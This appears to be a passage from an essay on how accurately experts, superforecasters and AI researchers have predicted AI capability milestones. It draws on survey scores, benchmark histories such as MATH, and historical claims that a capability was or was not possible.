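The last three dates of achievement need some explanation. In late 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. The payment site is harder to date, but coding agents that could work unaided on projects of this size came into wide use in 2025. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The milestone allows no further human input, so a strict grader would want to know how much mathematicians contributed.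 But even if a fully independent solution took another ten years, the forecast of 2050 would still be 14 years too late.

The two largest errors in the table are both in forecasts about difficult mathematics. The 2016 respondents' forecast for the Putnam was 26 years too late, and the 2023 respondents' forecast for the unsolved problem was 24 years too late. On the other four tasks from 2016, the median answer was off by at most five years.

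### How good was the 2016 survey?

The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked when AI would write good history essays, and the accuracy of its forecast depends on how one summarizes the answers. The median answer to one of the question's two wordings was 2023, which looks exactly right. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues combined both wordings, fitted curves to the answers and got 2026, which is three years too late.

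Scores for the whole list are more informative than single hits. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), was 0.19. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25.

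Levermore also tested how the score would change if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as fast. Either change worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had the general pace about right.

Most of the researchers' success came from predicting the overall pace, and they were much worse at predicting which tasks would be achieved first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31 percent chance, would have scored 0.21. The researchers did only slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because nobody in 2016 knew the total and because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. Their ranking was also better than chance, since randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once gave a worse score of 0.31.

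Alexander found no general bias in the 2016 answers either. Of the 12 milestones he could grade as early or late, six came sooner than the median forecast and six came later. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range to which the researchers had assigned nearly all their probability.

### The same tasks in 2022

The 2022 survey did far worse. By Alexander's count, AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than the median respondent had predicted, and none on time or late. It had already done three of them when AI Impacts sent out the questions. For example, AI beat champions at poker in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT accomplished five other tasks a few months after the survey, though the median respondents had placed them between four and ten years away. Respondents might have assumed that questions about tasks AI had already done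 referred to something harder, but that can't explain their errors on these five.

The count of nine to zero exaggerates the bias because Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, when a task predicted for 2027 could have come early but could not yet have come late. Better evidence of bias is that eight of the nine tasks arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10 percent chance of arriving. If the respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever arrive that early. The surprises weren't independent, since a single product was responsible for five of them, but the respondents had clearly given too little probability to fast progress.

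Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that suits how hard the task sounds, such as three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one, rather than forecasting a particular date. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will be one year early when asked in 2016 and five years late when asked in 2022. The survey data partly supports this suspicion. The two surveys were six years apart, and the median predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept to the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so the shift is a pattern in the group and doesn't show that individuals got worse at forecasting.

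If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey scored well partly by luck. He also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) in 2022 between the tasks that respondents expected soonest and the tasks that AI did first.

### Laundry, Angry Birds and house wiring

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and code but more slowly in games and robotics. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by about 2021. In the 2022 survey, the median answer was 2027. By 2025, robots could fold clothes in company demonstrations, but not at an employee's speed. Respondents in both surveys also expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds sooner than it would reach almost any other milestone on the list, but it still hadn't done so as of Alexander's review.

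The game forecasts are hard to score because the survey asked when tasks would be feasible, while graders can see only what laboratories have done and announced. Levermore points out that a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, so this kind of grading makes forecasts look too early. StarCraft II is a likely example. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best players by 2020 using only video of the screen. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of active players, but it received game data through a special interface, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. AlphaStar might have met the survey's definition with another year of effort. Laboratories may never have put serious money into Angry Birds.

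This explanation is less convincing for robots, because many companies have spent heavily on them. In 2023, respondents expected a robot to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, and AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem ten years after that. AI has already solved the problem, but no robot has yet wired a house.

A forecaster who only underestimated total investment in AI should predict dates that are too late for every task. The 2016 respondents predicted too late a date for the Putnam and too early a date for laundry, so they must also have misjudged either how hard the tasks were relative to each other, which is a technical error, or where the money would go, which is an economic one. The economic error could explain part of the pattern, since laboratories put most of their new money into language models. But they did so largely because the technique was working,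 so a better technical forecast would have improved the economic one too.

### Superforecasters did worse on AI

If researchers miss dates because they know too little outside their own field, people with broader knowledge should do better. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament bears on this. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams and could revise them.

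In 2025, the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the questions that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to results as good as those AI achieved by the summer of 2025.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
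|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had expected this around 2030 and the superforecasters around 2035, so their forecasts were about five and ten years too late.

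On every question in the table, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This is weak evidence against the idea that generalists are better at forecasting AI dates, because all four questions cover the same three years of AI progress and their results are strongly correlated. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have done better on all four. The experts may also have done better simply because people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI.

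The superforecasters are also an imperfect test of the common view. They have proven skill at estimating probabilities and avoiding common mistakes, but they were not chosen for their knowledge of chip factories or capital markets. Their poor result is mainly evidence against another explanation, that researchers get dates wrong because they lack general forecasting skill.

A larger set of questions also suggests that this skill helps less with AI. On Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives more weight to people with good records, users forecast 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Alexander reports that they beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

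### Economists and computer scientists predict the same future

The Institute's next project includes economists, so it tests the economic explanation more directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results of a survey that began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

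The four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts. The Institute compared the groups in pairs on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If economists know something about investment that computer scientists don't, it hardly changes their forecasts. Because the forecasts are so similar, the groups will turn out to be about equally accurate whatever happens.

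Economists could still be better at forecasting the intermediate steps. An economist might predict spending well and algorithms badly, a computer scientist might do the reverse, and both might reach the same date. The panel's published forecasts don't rule this out, because most of them are about outcomes rather than inputs.

Individual experts did disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. Knowing someone's profession doesn't help predict which side they will be on.

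The superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 percent of cases. Where the two groups differed, it was again usually the superforecasters who predicted slower progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the questions.

The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolved the question within a year and a half. Because substantial help was enough, the doubt about human input that affects the AI Impacts milestone does not arise here.

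The median expert's forecast of 60 percent has a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, since the event happened. The most confident quarter of experts, at 81 percent or more, score 0.04 or better, and the least confident quarter, at 30 percent or less, score 0.49 or worse. But a deadline of 2040 makes this a lenient test of timing. If the median expert had spread the 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of success by November 2026 would have been only about 6 percent. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but most of them presumably thought it would take much longer.

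### A question that did not ask for a probability

The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23 percent chance, which is the panel's most quoted and most disputed result.

Critics pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60 percent chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will choose the rapid scenario, and a 40 percent chance that none will. That expert could reasonably answer 60, the average outcome, or 100, the most likely one. Another expert could answer 23 because they are certain that progress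 will be ambiguous and that 23 percent of panelists will call it rapid. That answer isn't a probability of rapid progress. The Institute accepted the point and now reports the result as an expected share of panelists.

A second criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less had no lower option to choose. The Institute replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. It added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

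The software part of that criticism is much weaker now, because by late 2026 AI agents could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The objection about robots is still reasonable. The wording will affect any later scoring, since a panel choosing among three descriptions in 2030 will be voting on a definition as well as on the facts.

### Benchmarks and revenue in the same survey

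If economic ignorance is the main problem, forecasters should make larger errors about money than about technical results. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, provided a small test of this. About 400 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most questions were about benchmarks, including tests of software engineering, computer use, hacking and advanced mathematics, but one was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

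The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the results, but revenue reached roughly $30 billion, nearly double the median forecast. The common view predicts a result in this direction.

The revenue evidence comes from only one question in one year, though, and errors about revenue are hard to compare with errors about benchmarks. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, so a forecast of 80 percent can be at most 20 points too low, but revenue has no ceiling. The survey was also open to anyone, so it shows what informed followers of AI find difficult to forecast, which may differ for researchers.

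Revenue is also only indirectly connected to capability dates. It measures adoption, and it affects what AI can do only later, when companies spend the money on chips and research. Investors can also supply that money in advance. People who underestimated 2025 revenue by half still got the year's benchmarks about right, so their revenue error did not cause a capability error within twelve months. Over five or ten years it might, because a company that earns twice as much can eventually afford a much larger training run.

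The contrast with the persuasion tournament suggests that the time horizon matters more. Forecasters were close on benchmarks one year ahead but far too low three years ahead. The two surveys used different people and different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. But forecasters can already see most of the methods that laboratories will use in the next year, while they have to guess at some of the methods that will be in use in three years. For example, no leading product in 2022 used a model trained to reason at length before answering, a method that contributed a great deal to the mathematics results of 2025.

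### Too soon, then too late

In recent forecasts that were wrong, the predicted dates were mostly too late, but AI's most famous wrong predictions were much too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965, Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

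Ordinary researchers seem to have been more cautious than the famous ones, so the field's reputation for early overconfidence comes partly from which predictions people remember. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only a minority said within twenty years, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 percent of those who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

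Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala produced the best-known systematic study of such predictions, a 2012 analysis of 95 of them. Google DeepMind cited it to support its low opinion of AI forecasters. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and those that had already failed showed the same pattern. Müller and Bostrom mention the same tendency to say about 25 years whenever anyone asks. This fits Alexander's suspicion that people choose a number of years from now rather than a particular year. The analysis is weaker evidence about today's forecasts, because most of the predictions came from individuals who volunteered them, without probabilities or a common definition.

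Some recent predictions have also been too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not. Leaders of AI companies know more than almost anyone about planned spending and chip orders, and they predict much faster progress than the expert panel does. Their knowledge could make them more accurate on some questions, such as mathematics, where the panel's forecasts look too slow. But optimism also helps them raise money, so their record can't show how much economic knowledge alone improves forecasts.

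Of these older forecasts, the chess prediction best supports the common view. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It mainly searched through possible moves, a method researchers already used in the 1950s, but its specially built chips let it examine up to 200 million positions a second. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the champion, but the necessary hardware took decades to arrive.

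## Claims that a capability was or was not possible

Simon and Newell missed the date of their chess forecast by thirty years, but they were right that a computer could beat the champion. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling something impossible. If this holds for AI researchers, their claims that a capability is possible are trustworthy, but not their claims that one is impossible.

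Undated claims can't fairly test Clarke's view, because only a working system can settle them, and a working system always proves the optimist right. Every settled case therefore agrees with Clarke, and would even if the experts had guessed at random. Cases in which the expert also named a date, a budget, a method or a reason are more useful, because each of these can turn out wrong separately.

### Turing's billion digits

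Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

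Turing also estimated that the machine would need a memory of about 10^9 binary digits, roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he was using, and that it probably wouldn't have to be any faster. The main problem was writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill the memory.

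Computers had the memory Turing predicted by 2000. Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, calculates that a dollar bought about 100 million times as much memory in the mid-1990s as in 1948, and an ordinary home computer of 2000 with 128 megabytes held slightly more than 10^9 binary digits. But no program of 2000 could play the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the clearest success in 2025, when interrogators in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent. His date was about a quarter of a century too early.

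Turing's estimates don't fit the machines that succeeded. The Llama model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. At 16 binary digits each, they fill about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. Speed matters even more, because a computer doing a thousand operations a second, roughly the pace of 1950, would need about 26 years to produce each word or word fragment with this model.

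The delay came mostly from Turing underestimating the difficulty. Sixty programmers were always affordable, and the Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent something like a thousand person-years writing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand without producing a convincing conversationalist. Turing had also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. That is much closer to how language models work, but it took hardware that Turing considered unnecessary. Somebody could still write a program that plays the imitation game well and fits in 10^9 digits, so the feasibility claim stands even in its original form, though Turing admitted to having no very convincing positive arguments for it.

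### Four predictions from one banquet

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, contains four forecasts for the next ten years. The first three were that a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. The fourth, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. This forecast depended on what psychologists chose to do, and it is still false.

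Chess allows a rough calculation of how much of the delay was due to hardware. In 1957, a program by Alex Bernstein at IBM spent about eight minutes on a move and examined some 2,400 final positions, or five a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, 40 million times as many. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the pace Kurzweil gives for Moore's law, a gain of that size takes 38 years and would have arrived in 1995, two years before Deep Blue won in 1997. More money would not have made the original date of 1967 achievable, because matching Deep Blue's speed would have taken about 400,000 of that year's machines working together.

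However, Simon and Newell were counting on heuristics, the subject of their lecture, rather than raw speed. Heuristics are rules of thumb that let a program consider only a few promising moves, as strong human players do. If good heuristics had been as easy to find as they thought, the computers of 1967 might have been enough. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the recollections of an acquaintance of Simon's who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The difficulty was technical, and faster hardware eventually let programmers avoid it, so Simon and Newell were wrong about the method as well as the date.

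Simon's other famous forecast, that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a person can do, already separated feasibility from use. Muehlhauser (2016), a history of AI predictions, quotes the full 1960 passage. "Technologically", Simon wrote, machines would have the ability, but "economically" people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings or face to face with customers. Simon, an economist, was careful about adoption, and his error was in the technological claim.

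### The box in the pen

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had become the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951, published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His argument rests on one short story, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

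Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine knowledge about the sizes of things, but this would amount to supplying it with a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write this knowledge down for the machine. Language models learn it from ordinary text, and they now easily translate the sentence he chose as proof that machines couldn't produce "high-quality" translation. Whether they can translate everything at that quality is still arguable.

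A more modest negative claim from the same field was much more accurate. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, an American advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". This was a timing judgment, and it remained correct for decades.

In a third case, a theorem and a guess appeared in the same book. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable connections can't compute certain functions, such as whether a drawn figure is all in one piece, unless some units take input from very large parts of the picture. The proofs still hold, but Minsky and Papert also gave an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to networks with several layers would be sterile, and every modern language model is a network with many layers.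 Clarke's law doesn't apply to theorems. For example, Turing proved in the 1930s that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and more hardware can't change that.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill had never built an AI system when Britain's Science Research Council asked him to review the field. His 1973 report was mostly about the past, and he found that nothing in AI had yet had "the major impact that was then promised". He also gave a technical reason for pessimism, the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. Even the 40-million-fold speedup between Bernstein's program and Deep Blue adds only about five half-moves by plain search, or about ten with a standard method for skipping lines of play that can't affect the result.

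Lighthill was right about the arithmetic, but searching ten extra half-moves ahead greatly improved chess play. In Go, where the number of possible move sequences grows much faster, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 by learning which moves to consider. In a televised debate in 1973, Lighthill also argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. More than fifty years later, nobody sells a robot that can do most household or building work, so this claim has so far held up better than most of the optimistic forecasts of its time. It could still prove wrong, since Lighthill gave no date.

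Turing attributed negative claims of this kind to ordinary induction. People have seen thousands of machines, each clumsy and built for one purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing thought many of these limits came from small memories, and that saying machines can't behave in diverse ways amounted to saying they couldn't store much. On this account, experts are most likely to be wrong that a capability is impossible when the machines they are judging differ greatly in scale from the ones they know.

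### What language models would never learn

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview with Lex Fridman that a model trained on text could not learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. Like Bar-Hillel, LeCun correctly saw that the task needed knowledge of the physical world but underestimated how much of it a model could pick up indirectly. His broader view, that text alone won't produce a full understanding of physics, doesn't depend on this example and could still be right.

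Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues made a narrower claim in a 2024 position paper: "auto-regressive LLMs cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". An auto-regressive model produces text one piece at a time, each based on what came before. The group had tested such models on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The best ordinary model solved 63 percent of them, but none solved more than 5 percent when the group disguised the puzzles by renaming the objects and actions. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In the group's tests, it solved 98 percent of the plain puzzles and 53 percent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 percent of longer puzzles.

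This refuted the claim only if o1 is the kind of model the claim was about. The model still produces text one piece at a time, which suggests that the claim was wrong. Kambhampati's group classed it as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system, and if that is right, the claim about ordinary models still holds. But anyone who had concluded from the paper that planning was far off would have been proved wrong within months.

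Negative claims with dates are easier to score. One forecast from January 2026 was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judges that the forecast had turned out wrong well before the end of the year, though with some ambiguity. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed several things that AI would be unable to do in 2029. One was converting "arbitrary proofs in the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer can check. AI has since done this for some very hard proofs, but the word "arbitrary" sets a higher standard, which a system that converts nine proofs out of ten would not meet.

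### The MATH benchmark

The best-documented case is the MATH benchmark, because researchers recorded a feasibility judgment and forecasters recorded a timing judgment within months of each other. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. They gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics got 40 percent right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent. The best language model got 6.9 percent.

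Larger models did only slightly better than small ones on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent. They called this impractical and wrote that large gains would require new algorithms from the wider research community.

Two of their results are enough to reproduce the estimate. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9 percent. The score rose 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase in size, or about 1.28 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33.1 points would take another 26 orders of magnitude, or about 10^35 parameters. The measured range covered little more than one order of magnitude, but the conclusion didn't depend on an exact slope, because doubling it would still have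 required about 10^22 parameters.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind the MATH benchmark, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. For MATH, they predicted 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and slightly over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On June 30, 2022, Google released Minerva, a model that scored 50.3 percent.

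The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but this doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 score without any such limit. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, but the evidence is thin because nobody had polled researchers beforehand. He considered himself more optimistic than most colleagues and had still found the forecasts too bold. At least one person had also told the team that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

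### Which assumption failed?

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they made Minerva. They started from PaLM, a general language model that Google had trained in three sizes, and trained it further on mathematical web pages and research papers. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before each answer. To get the highest scores, they had it attempt each problem 64 times or more and took the most common answer.

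| Parameters | PaLM | After further training on mathematics | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues were roughly right about the effect of model size. Their trend line implies a score of about 10 percent for a model with 540 billion parameters, and the largest PaLM scored 8.8 percent. The comparison is loose because the two teams trained and prompted their models differently. PaLM's scores also rise faster with size than the trend line, by about 4 points per order of magnitude. But even at that rate, a model would need more than 10^19 parameters to reach 40 percent, which is equally infeasible.

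The assumption that everything except size would stay the same was wrong. Further training on mathematics added 25 points to the largest model, and voting added another 17. With both, a model of 62 billion parameters passed 40 percent, about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the extrapolation required. Accuracy also rises much faster with size in the last column, by almost 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters, roughly ten times the 2021 slope.

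The paper was therefore not strictly wrong to claim that scale alone would be impractical if the trend continued, since nobody reached 40 percent by scale alone. Its further claim that progress would need new algorithms is harder to grade. Voting and prompting for step-by-step reasoning were new enough that the main papers on both appeared in 2022, after the forecasts. Yet both are simple, and neither changed the network's design. Lewkowycz and colleagues name their training data as the main novelty of their work. A strict reader could call all of this ordinary refinement and conclude that known methods had been sufficient.

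Hendrycks and colleagues had tested two of the methods that later helped solve the problem. Training on mathematics exercises helped a small model as much as a 130-fold increase in size. When they had GPT-2 write out its solutions before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because one early mistake spoiled the steps after it. They noted that writing out solutions might help once models became more reliable, and it did. This is a good reason to distrust negative results from small models.

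Money and hardware explain very little of this miss. Several laboratories could have afforded the 62-billion-parameter model in 2021, but the forecasters did not foresee what better data and a few simple techniques would do. The error did not recur the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that the new MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his updated forecast, close to the middle. By early 2025, the best models were scoring above 97 percent on a standard sample of the problems.

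The paper on MATH also made positive judgments, which people quote less often. It said that if scaling continued, a few more orders of magnitude should be enough to solve HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Models scored above 90 percent on that test by 2024, although better methods had contributed there as well.

### Once, and every time

The word "possible" is ambiguous because a capability can be demonstrated and still be too unreliable to use. In 1995, for example, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and the brake. Anyone who said that year that computers could steer cars on highways was right. But a person had to steer for about 50 miles, so the van needed a driver in the seat the whole time.

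Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, twenty-five years after the 1995 demonstration, and by 2026 it was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several cities. Handling the last 2 percent took laser sensors, detailed maps and neural networks far more capable than those of 1995. The demonstration showed only that the methods of its time could handle an ordinary stretch of highway. A forecaster who treated that as the same capability as driving a taxi would have expected driverless taxis much too soon.

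Language models have a similar gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

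The test overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model had already got it wrong. But even a low failure rate adds up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job without error only 54 percent of the time.

Trying again doesn't always help, because some failures aren't random. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive judgments about images, attributes 53 percent of failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. Voting among many attempts,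 which helped so much on MATH, can't correct a mistake that a model makes almost every time.

Both halves of Clarke's law are therefore harder to assess when reliability is considered. Something claimed to be possible can be demonstrated decades before it works reliably. One success can seem to refute a claim that a system would never do a task, though the claim may have meant that the system would never do it reliably. LeCun's claim about the table is wrong under either reading, but whether Marcus's claim about arbitrary proofs is wrong depends on which reading applies.

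### Memorable mistakes

Collections of failed predictions make experts look worse at forecasting than they are. If researchers make 200 claims of impossibility and 10 turn out wrong, books and websites will quote those 10 for decades. A reader who knows only those 10 will think such claims are always wrong.

Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it, and that the article contained many other errors, including one in Alan Turing's first name. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a joke by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that it would take from four to four hundred years. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at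 "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He was judging feasibility and said almost nothing about timing, and few people would remember his remark as a failed forecast.

Other apparent errors may have been reasonable at the time. The physicist Enrico Fermi is often said to have dismissed the nuclear chain reaction as a remote possibility a few years before he built the first reactor. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that if Fermi meant a 10 percent chance, he may have been well calibrated, since events with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen. Only a fair sample of his predictions could show whether he was. The same problem arises in judging Yudkowsky's record. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* lists some of his mistakes but labels its examples as cherry-picked.

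Correct negative claims get less attention. In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost to a computer in 1989. Because he set a deadline, his claim was a timing judgment, and it was correct. Levy knew chess better than computing, and he understood how hard the task was.

Positive claims are biased the other way, because a late arrival doesn't count against them. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors that grades its own predictions, attributes its misses to "Timing, more than direction". One miss was a prediction that a group would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which the report marked wrong after a year but which later came true. Simon and Newell set no date when they predicted that machines would handle the full range of human problems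 "in a visible future". In 2020, the blog Conversable Economist judged that future to be still some distance away, but without a date the claim couldn't be proved false.

### Do known methods suffice for general AI?

The largest feasibility dispute is still open. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident that "we know how to build AGI". Two months later, LeCun said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. He has since left Meta to start a company developing systems that instead learn to predict how the physical world changes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds a position in between and has suggested that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. Most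 researchers in the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman's claim to know how to build a system may have allowed for research that OpenAI expected to finish along the way, while LeCun rejected scaling by itself. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2030 from a language model with a new form of memory, Altman could say that the basic method was known in 2025, and LeCun could say that scaling was not enough. MATH is ambiguous in the same way, on a much smaller question.

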